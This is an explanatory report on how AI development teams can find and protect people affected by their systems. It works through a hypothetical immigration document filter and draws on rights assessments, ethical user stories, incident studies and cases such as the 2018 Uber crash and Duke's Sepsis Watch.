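Mantelero also explains why an ordinary data protection assessment isn't enough. Teams are supposed to consider other rights in these assessments, but in practice they give those rights little attention. They justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures how they weighed anything else. A team assessing the filter could confirm that the agency stores every birth certificate securely without considering what happens to a family when the software misreads one.

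### What an average can hide

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and each currently waits 30 weeks for a decision. With the filter, 980 of them wait only 10 weeks. The translation tool garbles the documents of the other 20, so the agency wrongly refuses them, and they win their appeals after 130 weeks. The average wait is now:

(980 × 10 + 20 × 130) ÷ 1,000 = 12.4 weeks

The agency could truthfully announce that it had cut the average wait by more than half. But 20 people now wait two and a half years, over four times as long as before and long enough for a child who was 16 when the application went in to become an adult.

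Averaging across rights causes a similar problem. According to Rijo, the annex to Mantelero's note gives examples of AI affecting rights under 35 articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Suppose a team rated the filter under all 35, from 1 for low risk to 4 for very high. If the risk to family life were very high and every other risk low, the average would be 38 ÷ 35, or about 1.09. The filter would look almost harmless, and including more irrelevant rights would lower the average further.

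The numbers are also arbitrary. "Very high" is worse than "low", but there is no reason to score it as exactly four times worse, and a team that scored "very high" as 100 would get a very different average.

The total benefit is a real argument for the filter. The 980 applicants save 20 weeks each, or 19,600 weeks altogether, while the other 20 lose 100 weeks each, or 2,000 in total, and the people who save time have families too. But the agency could also send badly translated files to a human translator, which would keep nearly all of the benefit and spare the 20. If it looked only at the average, it would have no reason to look for this option, because the average doesn't show that anything is wrong.

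Rating each right separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because a team can still average across people within a single right. The number of people a harm could reach affects the rating, so a grave harm to 20 of 1,000 applicants may be rated too low. The team can guard against this by rating the right to family life separately for applicants whose documents need translating, but only if it has already listed them as a group.

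Two rights can also conflict, as when the developers need former applicants' nationalities for a bias check and those applicants want that data deleted. Rating both rights shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it. European courts generally ask whether a limit on a right serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and is proportionate, and a team can ask the same. For example, it can ask whether a small sample of old files would be enough for the check, and whether the developers could delete the nationalities afterwards.

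The ratings depend on the skill of the people who make them. Many people who work on high-risk systems don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI*, which summarises interviews with developers, deployers and experts. The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to make such assessments. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free desktop program that Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, released for them in October 2026. Users rate four risk indicators for each affected right. A program like this can stop a team from skipping a step, but the team still has to judge how bad it is to miss two years of a child's life.

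### Simulating the disagreement

Before weighing conflicting claims, a team has to know what the parties disagree about. They may not agree that a risk exists. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate and compare the viewpoints of different stakeholders.

The researchers invented three systems: a medical assistant that decides whether a patient needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle, and a fraud detector that blocks bank transactions. For each system, they had the language model GPT-4o name nine groups of stakeholders, including users and people affected directly or indirectly. For each group, such as "surgeons using" the medical assistant, they wrote a sentence and had the model reword it in six ways, some of which changed only the spelling or punctuation.

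An IBM tool called Risk Atlas Nexus then used a language model to pick the risks for each sentence from a standard catalogue. The researchers kept a risk for a group only if it came up in every version of the sentence that produced any risks. Another tool, GloVE, generated reasons as rules stating that something is a risk *if* certain things are true, *despite* certain others.

Yadav and colleagues counted a conflict whenever at least two groups differed on whether something was a risk. They found conflicts on 20 of 30 risks for the fraud detector, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant.

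The generated reasons are probably more useful to a reviewer than these totals. The researchers looked for pairs in which one group's "if" resembled another group's "despite", a sign that both had considered the same factor but drawn opposite conclusions. In their example, one stakeholder sees no risk as long as a human always reviews the decision, while another sees a risk even with human review. For the immigration filter, a manager and an applicant might disagree in this way about the caseworker's check. The team could then investigate how long caseworkers spend on each refusal and how often they overturn one.

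The conflict rates are hard to interpret. One dissenting group out of nine creates a conflict. A risk that the strict rule eliminated for every group counts as agreement, which may partly explain the medical assistant's low rate. Because a single rewording can eliminate a risk for one group, some conflicts may come from the phrasing rather than the group's position. Yadav and colleagues don't report how often two sets of rewordings for the *same* group would conflict, which would help separate real differences from noise.

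No surgeon, patient or bank customer took part in the study, so the viewpoints are a model's guesses about what such people would think. The paper acknowledges that generated stakeholders may miss much of the complexity of real situations. The viewpoints can suggest a disagreement worth investigating, but they can't show how many patients hold a view or how strongly they hold it. The labels are also limited to "risk" and "not a risk", so they don't measure severity, which would help in deciding whose claim should weigh more.

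In the fraud-detection case, the model listed no risks for one group under any wording, and the researchers dropped that group from the results. A review team that got the same output would have to find out whether those people were safe or the model had missed the risks they faced.

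## How do affected people's needs become requirements that developers build?

Developers can't build "treat applicants fairly" until someone turns it into a statement about what the immigration filter does, and then into a test the filter can pass or fail. On most software projects, the statement goes into the backlog, the team's ordered list of pending work, and developers build the items near the top.

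### From a claim to a test

The chain starts with a claim, which is what a person wants or fears. The claim rests on a value, such as privacy or a fair hearing. The team writes a requirement that protects the value, and an acceptance test to check whether the developers have met the requirement. The examples below use invented details to show the chain for two people affected by the filter.

| Step | Caseworker | Applicant who never uses the filter |
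|---|---|---|
| Claim | "I have to sign refusals that the software recommends, and I can't see why it recommends them." | "A bad translation of my papers shouldn't get me refused." |
| Value | Professional judgement | A fair hearing |
| Requirement | The filter shows which passages lowered an application's score. | The filter never recommends refusal if it can't translate the papers reliably. It sends the file for full examination. |
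| Acceptance test | Testers plant one known fault, such as an expired passport, in each of 50 sample files. The screen names the fault in all 50. | Testers run 200 old files twice, once with the machine translation and once with a professional one. No file gets a refusal recommendation only in the machine-translated run. |

Developers should identify the value behind a claim before they write a requirement, because people often attach a solution to their claim, and it may not be the best one. A claim can also contain two values. If the applicant says "somebody should read my papers properly", a better translation tool can make the reading more accurate, but it doesn't meet the applicant's request that a person read them.

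*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) advises teams to collect ethical requirements from the people whose data is affected, as well as from users and business owners. It also advises them to make these requirements measurable and to avoid ones that nobody can verify.

Even a measurable test needs care. If none of 200 randomly chosen files fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 150 people in every 10,000. The 200 files might include only three in Tigrinya, so testers would need a separate sample for each language. Somebody also has to decide what "reliably" means. A strict threshold prevents more wrongful refusals but puts more applicants in the slow queue.

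### A template made for users

Many teams write requirements as user stories. The usual template, which dates from 2001, is "As a [role], I can [action], so that [goal]". The caseworker's need fits this template easily: "As a caseworker, I can see which passages lowered an application's score, so that I can decide for myself whether to refuse it."

The user story format doesn't fit the applicant well. She sends her papers to the agency and waits, so "As an applicant, I can..." has no obvious ending. A team in a hurry will probably write the story for the caseworker instead: "As a caseworker, I can see a warning about a poor translation, so that I make fewer mistakes." This feature is useful, but it protects the applicant only if a busy caseworker acts on the warning. The only stated benefit is the caseworker's, so if caseworkers say they can do without the warning, the team has no recorded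 reason to keep it.

In a better rewrite, the system takes the action and the last part still states the applicant's loss: "As an applicant who never uses the filter, I need it to send my file to a person when it can't translate my papers reliably, so that a bad translation doesn't get me refused."

The team could also give her an active role, for example "I can correct what the software read before anyone decides". That makes her a direct stakeholder, and it catches errors that the filter doesn't detect. But she has to notice the mistake herself, perhaps in a language she reads badly, so this works better as an addition than as a replacement.

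Some of her needs apply to the whole system. Accuracy in every language, for example, matters when the filter reads, scores and sorts a file. A team can add such a need to the acceptance criteria of every user story that the need affects, so that the fast track the agency badly wants isn't finished until it passes the language test. A separate story about accuracy would be easier to postpone.

User stories are already written for roles other than the user. Negri-Ribalta, Sanchez Chamorro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance* that user stories began as a way to express users' needs, but engineers now write them to set technical constraints and sponsors to set budget limits. One earlier project drew stories from an EU cybersecurity directive for six roles, none of them an ordinary end user.

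Negri-Ribalta and colleagues interviewed 70 legal experts, analysed 21 data protection laws and turned the results into stories for data protection officers, who oversee how an organisation handles personal data. Unlike the applicant, an officer can come to a meeting and reject the work. But the officer's goal is compliance, and an agency can handle the applicant's data lawfully and still refuse her because of a bad translation. It seems best to keep the applicant in the story and name the officer, or someone else with authority, to check it.

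### Starting from a loss

System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety-critical fields such as aviation, doesn't need the affected person to do anything. Safety engineers start with a loss that nobody should suffer and work back to what the system must never do. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) adapts this method to AI ethics.

In the worked example, the loss is that the system can no longer explain its choices in a way all users understand. One hazard, a state that could lead to that loss, is that the system gives a wrong explanation. The analyst lists possible causes, such as unsuitable data, and writes the constraint that the system must not give a wrong explanation. Design recommendations follow, then requirements, each with a way to verify it. One requirement is that the data used to evaluate explanations resembles the data the system actually receives. Testers check this without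 looking at the system's inner workings.

The applicant's case fits this chain better than it fits a user story, because nobody has to invent an action for her. The loss is a wrongful refusal, the hazard is that the filter scores a file it can't read, and the constraint is the requirement in the table.

E-LENS begins with a list of stakeholders and a "strategic dependency model", a diagram of what each party wants and whom it relies on to get it. Zhou and Chen name seven groups: AI suppliers, the suppliers' administrators, regulators, administrators of the assurance system, ethics validators (who check the supplier's evidence), AI users, and visitors or the general public. The diagram leaves out both groups of administrators and the public. Their case study is software that shortlists job applicants, but applicants aren't among the seven groups. "AI users" are people who rely on the system's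 output to make decisions, which here means recruiters. The case study does address applicants' interests by requiring the software to be free of gender bias, but the diagram includes no one who depends on the system for a fair chance at a job.

A team could fix this by adding the missing party to the diagram. The visa applicant relies on the translation supplier for accurate text, on the developers for the rule that sends unreadable files to a person, and on a caseworker to spend enough time reading her file. The caseworker's time isn't a software requirement. If the agency allows two minutes per file, the software can pass every test and her file will still not be read properly.

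### Keeping the link to the person

Months later, a developer may notice that the translation rule slows the queue and propose removing it. If no one recorded why the rule exists, it will look like an inefficiency.

IEEE 7000, the standard whose value register was mentioned earlier, is meant to preserve that record. Sarah Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, explains in Technology and Society that the team turns the register into "ethical value requirements" and then designs the system around the risks to those values. A separate process covers how the team shares information about this work. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), calls for values to be traceable through the description of how the system will operate, the requirements and the design.

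For the filter, the trail would link "a fair hearing" in the register to the translation requirement, and that requirement to the rule and its threshold. The developer who wants to delete the rule can then see which applicants it protects, and a reviewer can spot any value that never led to a requirement.

The trail shows that someone connected the entries, but not that the connection makes sense. A team could link "a fair hearing" to a requirement for politely worded refusal letters and still have a complete record. The work also takes time, and Spiekermann reports that many members of the group stressed that engineers get too little time and autonomy for such requirements. The standard is voluntary and, according to its introduction, easier to apply where management commits enough time and resources.

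### Ethical user stories

Adding one field to the user story keeps the link and takes less work. Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024), in *Making ethics practical*, call the result an ethical user story. It has the usual three parts and acceptance criteria, plus an "ethical reference" to the part of an ethical framework it is based on. The framework can be any guideline or method, and they used ECCOLA, the card deck that several of them had helped to develop.

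One of their examples comes from a project that uses AI to manage passenger flow in a harbour. A passenger wants to make sure that the system doesn't store their data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The ethical reference is ECCOLA's card on privacy and data. As with the visa applicant, the need doesn't fit the template well, because "make sure" isn't something a passenger can do in the system. A tester can check one of the acceptance criteria, that the system anonymises or destroys identifying data within the legal time limit, but a lawyer would have to check another, that it "follows the GDPR".

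Halme and colleagues collected 254 ethical user stories from that project. Staff from companies and research institutes discussed the cards in three online workshops and left 367 notes, which eight university researchers on the project turned into stories. Some stories were purely technical, such as those about backups, but counted as ethical because of the concern behind them. In an earlier round, 27 students wrote 137 stories on their own, and evaluators judged 54 of them ethical. The ethical stories took no longer to write than the rest, and the average for all stories was 18 minutes. But a story counted as ethical only if it matched something in ECCOLA, so this count would miss any concern that the deck lacks.

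*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) also says that such stories make ethical requirements traceable in both directions but are hard to scale to larger projects.

### The 2021 experiment

The best evidence on whether ethics cards change what teams write comes from the first round of this research, a 2021 classroom experiment at the University of Jyväskylä. Fifteen teams of three to five master's students spent six weeks on a project for a real company and wrote 298 user stories in total.

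Nine teams used four ECCOLA cards: Stakeholder Analysis, Privacy and Data, System Security, and System Reliability. The other six teams had control cards, which also included a Stakeholder Analysis card and covered functional and non-functional requirements but didn't discuss ethics. All teams began with the stakeholder card and wrote functional stories, wrote non-functional ones in the second week, and revised their stories every week after that.

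The researchers coded each story by subject and by whether its human or technical side dominated. They also marked each story pass or fail on the six INVEST quality criteria: independent of other stories, negotiable, valuable to the buyer or user, possible to estimate, small, and testable.

| Measure | ECCOLA teams | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| Stories written | 179 | 119 |
| Human-centred | 61% | 31% |
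| Technology-centred | 38% | 65% |
| Concerned with usability | 29% | 9% |
| Concerned with people's agency | 8% | 2% |
| Concerned with security | 15% | 15% |
| Average INVEST score | 60.68% | 53.17% |
| Passed as independent | 69.92% | 46.54% |

The share of human-centred stories nearly doubled, and average quality was about 7.5 percentage points higher. But the themes on the cards appeared no more often. For example, the ECCOLA teams had a card about security but wrote about security exactly as often as teams without one. The cards may therefore have changed the point of view students wrote from more than the subjects they wrote about.

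The experiment can't show what stakeholder analysis contributed, because both groups had a card for it. The difference must have another cause, perhaps the other ECCOLA cards or the lecture on ethical frameworks that, according to Halme and colleagues, only the ECCOLA teams attended. Those teams also had more experience with agile development, where user stories are routine, which might explain some of the gap in quality. The sample is also small, because there were only 15 teams and stories by the same team tend to resemble each other.

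"Human-centred" is also a broader label than it sounds, and would include a simpler menu for the caseworker. Usability had one of the largest increases, so many of the extra human-centred stories may have been about the system's users, and the 61% doesn't measure how often students thought about anyone other than users.

The lack of effect on themes fits the earlier classroom tests, in which fewer teams used the cards on ethical principles than used the other cards. The researchers judged use by how much students wrote on the cards, from nothing to full sentences. *ECCOLA* reports that the cards on accountability and other issues specific to AI ethics were among the least used, and that students seemed to find many of the principles difficult or irrelevant even with practical examples. The researchers have since rewritten the deck, but concrete questions are probably still easier to work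 from, because "Who can correct a misread date?" is already close to a requirement, while a team that gets a card about accountability has to work out the whole requirement itself.

### Where findings stall

Developers may leave even a well-written ethical user story at the bottom of the backlog. Halme and colleagues still want to understand how companies prioritise these stories and whether they build them. Many findings may never even become requirements. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) reports a survey of AI practitioners in which 21 participants specified functional requirements for the AI part of their systems, 15 specified data requirements, and only six specified ethical requirements.

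*Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) gives the closest look at what happens inside organisations. It reports interviews with 22 people who, since June 2021, had used the Data Ethics Canvas, the Open Data Institute's one-page worksheet of questions. Most had used it in workshops, and all 22 said it had helped to identify ethical issues in a project and ways to address them.

After the workshops, the people who ran them often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results, or even whether the group had worked out what to do. Several thought sessions of one to three hours were too short to produce follow-up actions. One interviewee said the canvas identifies a potential harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Another said it was very difficult to act on the list without specialist knowledge. Participants may also lack the authority to act on a finding. Almost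 all of them came from inside the organisation. None of the interviewees described a formal evaluation of whether the canvas had changed anything.

Some findings did make it into a document or decision that the organisation already took seriously. Two interviewees had seen the canvas stop a project that was too risky, and others had seen it reassure people enough to let one go ahead. Elsewhere, teams added the findings to a risk register, used them to brief senior managers, or wrote down a set of challenges that they returned to whenever they made a decision.

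These accounts are probably somewhat optimistic. The interviewees spoke from memory, and most were champions of the canvas. Seven of them worked for the institute that publishes it, and two of the three researchers worked there part-time. If even enthusiasts lose track of their findings, less committed teams are unlikely to do better.

Making the follow-up compulsory may help. One interviewee's organisation had built its own version of the canvas, which product managers use to check whether people have thought the issues through. Another interviewee had used a workshop to persuade senior staff, who then introduced mandatory ethics activities with strict requirements to act on any concern. But when the Jyväskylä researchers stopped requiring students to use RESOLVEDD, the business-ethics procedure they had tried before ECCOLA, the students' commitment quickly disappeared.

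The immigration agency may find this harder than a company would. In one interviewee's experience, public bodies and non-profits engaged more with the canvas than private firms did but were less likely to make it part of how they work.

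## Which affected people tend to be missed, and why?

A team can only write requirements for people it has thought of. Users usually come to mind first, but they are often not the ones who get hurt. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. Most harmed people who weren't interacting with the system.

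### Who gets hurt in reported incidents

The researchers took the incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept those in which a generative system was at fault. For each incident, they recorded up to two harmed parties, up to two kinds of harm and every contributing failure.

One classification divides harmed parties into seven types. Three interact with the system on purpose: individual users, organisations that use it, and its developers or deployers. The four that don't are outside individuals (such as the subject of a deepfake), outside organisations (such as a magazine that unknowingly receives machine-written stories), communities such as visual artists, and society as a whole.

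The most common harms were to people's autonomy, a category that includes impersonation, and all but one of these fell on outsiders. Only damage to reputation tended to fall on people who were interacting with the system.

| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
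| Release | 9 | A use that the developer failed to anticipate (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography (198) |

Some incidents involved failures at more than one stage, so the counts add up to more than 499. Malicious use played a part in about 40% of incidents. False statements were the failure that most often hurt the system's users, so a team that checks only whether its model's answers are correct is mostly protecting users.

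These numbers depend on what gets reported. Deepfakes make good news stories, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in testing. Both collections define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up over years. When a report was unclear about whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case.

The study also counts people who were harmed, whether or not a review missed them. For example, the makers of an app that makes people in photographs look naked presumably know whom it hurts.

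An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They looked at 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, and the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI causes harm in a different way, and a small study of 35 incidents with synthetic voices supports this view. But the two larger studies also used different methods, since Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents and Li and colleagues classified them by hand.

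The immigration filter scores applications and doesn't generate anything, so the 2025 result may not apply to it. Researchers working on a system like this might miss the applicants if they don't think a person "interacts" with software that reads their application.

### The people behind the data

Developers rarely report on the people who label and moderate their data. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 186 reports that developers published when they released foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. Only about 8% of them covered this labour. Outside researchers can hardly supply the missing information, because only the developer knows how many labellers worked on a model and in which countries.

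A developer may have considered these workers without reporting on them. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 "secondary stakeholders", people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They wanted to know whether people understood what their contribution was for, had agreed to it, and had any say in what happened next.

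Fiona (a pseudonym) had a contract as a content moderator but didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. At the interview, the company told her the job "might be slightly challenging". She had to watch videos from the war in her home country. She and her fellow moderators had nightmares and suicidal thoughts, and she said they never had a chance to talk to anyone about what they had seen.

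Katie labelled images on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. She stopped when one task was to tag photographs of border crossings, because she realised her work could serve a purpose she disagreed with. She had always been free to refuse a task, but she hadn't known enough about how her work might be used to want to refuse.

Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that companies were training language models on her community's posts. She objected, but she could opt out only by leaving the community.

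Falen, who labels therapy sessions for a mental health company, had a much better experience. She is glad to do the work and can ask for a different session if one is too distressing. The filter's developers could offer the same option to annotators who read strangers' letters about family breakdown, but only if they have thought about those annotators.

The researchers recruited interviewees through research groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where well-informed and dissatisfied people are probably overrepresented. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people get left out than of how often this happens.

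### Decision subjects

Even developers who know that their system judges people can describe its effects from someone else's point of view. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a statement of broader impact with each paper. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined 35 of the accepted papers. Some authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" to mean obstacles to deploying the technology. Others recognised only war or mass disaster as harm. Authors often ignored how serious a harm could be for an individual.

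Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that an affected person may be neither a user nor a developer but someone the system rates, such as an academic on the website Rate My Professors. The E-LENS case study missed a similar group when it listed recruiters, but not job applicants, as stakeholders in recruitment software.

The paper doesn't count how many statements showed each pattern, and it used whichever papers were already online. It also found better examples, including one statement about how the new method might harm people who review and annotate data for a living.

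Decision subjects are sometimes included. Ajmani and colleagues note that research on child welfare algorithms often involves the parents affected. In one project they cite, involving parents gave a fuller picture of where the algorithm might fall short. But the family in a child welfare case is much harder to overlook than a rejected visa applicant abroad.

### Bystanders: the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber test car was driving itself towards her at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) identifies Herzberg as the victim of the collision.

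The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, the system switched several times between "unknown object" and "vehicle" |
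| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually |
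| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

The system never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as something that had only just appeared. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, the system assumed no destination for pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could still work out from their speed that they were crossing, but only if it kept recognising them as pedestrians.

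Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the pause, the system wasn't designed to brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, so the operator was the main protection left for someone in Herzberg's position.

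The way the software handled jaywalkers was one of several failures behind the crash. The probable cause, according to the NTSB, was that the operator was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its poor supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

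Anyone drawing up a stakeholder list can still learn from this failure. Uber's engineers had thought of pedestrians, since the software had a category for them. But they designed it around pedestrians who cross at crosswalks, and many don't. "Pedestrians" was too general an entry, as "applicants" is for the immigration filter.

Someone at Uber may have thought of jaywalkers before the crash. The NTSB criticised the company for failing to manage the "anticipated" risk of its system's limitations, which suggests that Uber knew about at least some of them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision.

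### Workers who absorb the extra labour

A review can list a group and still miss how the system will burden them. The nurses who worked with Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, are an example. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to diagnose early. In 2016, according to Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the health system's leaders set up a team of statisticians, data scientists, data engineers and clinicians to work on the problem. The resulting tool estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis.

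Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the alerts and passed them to doctors in the emergency department. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) explains that exchanging information was harder because the nurses didn't see the patients themselves. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious and wanted to know why the software had flagged a particular patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

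The nurses worked around this by using what they knew about the emergency team's schedules and developing new routines for raising an alert, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. They also had to think about how to bring a risk score to a doctor who outranked them. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" because the tool had disrupted working relationships that somebody then had to mend. They found that the nurses did most of it and that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

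Before the pilot's results were out, hospital managers said that care for sepsis patients had "dramatically improved". If they were right, the nurses deserve a good part of the credit.

The project team, which included clinicians, knew that nurses would use the tool. But a stakeholder table could have correctly recorded that nurses would get earlier warnings and still left out the hours they would spend persuading doctors. Caseworkers at the immigration agency could be in the same position when an applicant's lawyer phones to ask why the software recommended refusal.

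Other evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond one hospital. Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that AI tools for clinical decisions change who does what and who decides, which often raises the risk of burnout when hospitals don't redesign work around the tools. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that nurses still carry the risk when an alert is wrong.

AI tools sometimes create extra work for people who never adopted them. Li and colleagues had to add a new type of harm to their list, "overburdening ecosystems", for cases such as magazines that received so many poor AI-written submissions that their editors stopped accepting online submissions.

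### Children, neighbours of data centres, and those who can't speak

The evidence is thinner for groups that seldom speak for themselves, such as children. Children do come to harm. The 2025 incidents include fake nude pictures of teenagers, and in another reported incident, players got a text-based game to write sexual stories about children. But Li and colleagues sorted people by their relationship to the system, not by age, so their counts can't show how often the victims were children. A review can easily make the same mistake, because a child may appear in the filter's data only as a name and date of birth in a parent's file.

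People who live near data centres rarely appear in the incident collections. AI's heavy use of resources was a factor in only three of the 499 cases. This count is a poor measure of the actual harm, because a data centre can draw on local water for years without causing anything that counts as an incident.

Developers also report less on the environment than they used to. Reuel and colleagues scored the detail of each report from 0 to 3. The average for environmental impact was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the 11 models released in the same quarter of 2025. One developer said the environment had become a "touchy subject". Another said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal the postcode of their data centre, and without a location a reviewer can't identify the people who live nearby. The scores cover only energy and emissions,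 but it is fairly safe to infer that developers who leave these out also leave out the effects on nearby residents.

The evidence that animals and future people are missed comes mostly from definitions. Li and colleagues define harm as an outcome that negatively affects "people and their interests". In one of their incidents, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. They recorded this as harm to the user, assuming the advice was wrong. The dog could not appear among the seven types of stakeholder because the definition covers only harm to people.

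Future people tend to be missed because they can't report an incident, answer a survey or complain about being left out. If the agency later retrains the filter on decisions that the filter itself influenced, the results will affect applicants 20 years from now, including some who haven't been born yet. A team can include them by asking how long the system's effects could last, which is a question in the Turing Institute's template.

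### Why teams miss them

There are at least four plausible reasons why some affected people are missed. None of these studies compared reviews that differed only in the suspected cause, so the evidence for each cause is indirect. It is also much stronger for some causes than for others.

Developers can miss affected people because they focus on paying customers. Their own accounts give fairly direct evidence of this. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another explained that business customers worry about their reputation and so focus on toxic output, while bias seems less of a threat to them. The fall in environmental reporting also suggests this, since developers had already shown that they could do it.

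Ten interviews are a small sample, and they concern what developers measure and publish, so they don't show that the same motive keeps people off stakeholder lists. But if a company measures only what its customers ask about, customer demand probably also influences whom it lists.

People affected by a system's ordinary use tend to be missed when authors imagine malfunctions instead. NeurIPS asked authors about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". An author can answer both parts without considering what happens when the system works as intended and people use it normally. For the filter, such an answer would leave out the possibility that it learns exactly what its developers wanted, including past caseworkers' harshness towards some nationalities. In the Uber crash, the car reported no sensor or system faults. It hit a person doing something common that its designers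 hadn't properly provided for.

A survey found a similar habit among the public. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 US adults short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. Some participants read only what someone was using it for, and had to suggest what could go wrong. They mentioned poor output in 27.8% of their answers and false statements in 26.7%. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data, although both are common in reported incidents.

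The other participants read what had gone wrong and tended to rate problems with people's behaviour as more likely than other failures. For example, everyone who read about students secretly using the chatbot for their essays thought it very likely. People may therefore easily recognise such a problem once someone describes it, even though they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

Participants also seem more likely to consider bystanders when the scenario includes a particular one. In a scenario about cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, they often mentioned bodily injury. The friend never uses the chatbot, but it is hard to read the scenario without worrying about them.

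The survey has some weaknesses as evidence about reviews. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which may have made them less likely to think of users as the source of harm. About 93% already used generative AI, but probably few had built a generative AI system. Researchers have observed the pattern in both the survey and the conference statements, but the explanation is still a guess. Boyarskaya and colleagues "conjecture" that a failure of imagination is often to blame. An author who wants a paper accepted or a product launched may also think of a harm but leave it out.

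**Supply chains can hide what happens downstream.** In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that each organisation in an AI supply chain can usually see only the part it manages. They give the example of a chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's employees. When an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, the system looks up their recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a response. A passing moment of stress ends up as a formal report. The classifier's supplier might never learn that its output leads to a report about an employee.

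This is a made-up example in a theoretical paper, so the cause is inferred, but it does fit some real cases. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention software built to tell whether product reviews were positive or negative, which others later used to predict suicidal intent. Its original developers could have listed every shopper and shopkeeper and still missed the people it would eventually assess. Affected people can also be unaware of the system. Fiona, for instance, didn't know that her moderation work fed an AI system.

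Some affected people are missed because there are too many to contact individually. Maddie, a researcher interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues, often trains models on public datasets. She believes in individual consent but saw no way to get it from everyone whose writing a dataset contains. She wrote articles to inform the public instead, which felt "hollow" because she couldn't tell whether they reached the right people.

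Sabrina, a researcher and moderator, disagreed that scale was the real obstacle. Platforms could ask each user for permission, she said, but "they don't have to". Maddie also thought asking everyone would be possible if platforms were better designed. If they are right, platforms don't ask partly because they have no incentive to, and the attention to paying customers has a similar cause.

Scale also better explains why teams don't consult people than why they don't list them. The filter's developers can write "former applicants whose files trained the software" in a few seconds, whether there are 500 of them or five million.

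## Do checklists, workshops and language models help teams find the people they miss?

Checklists, workshops and language models are meant to help teams think of people they would otherwise miss. They probably help people think of more harms, but it is much less clear whether they help teams find more of the right people, because most studies count harms or risks rather than stakeholders.

### What a fair test would measure

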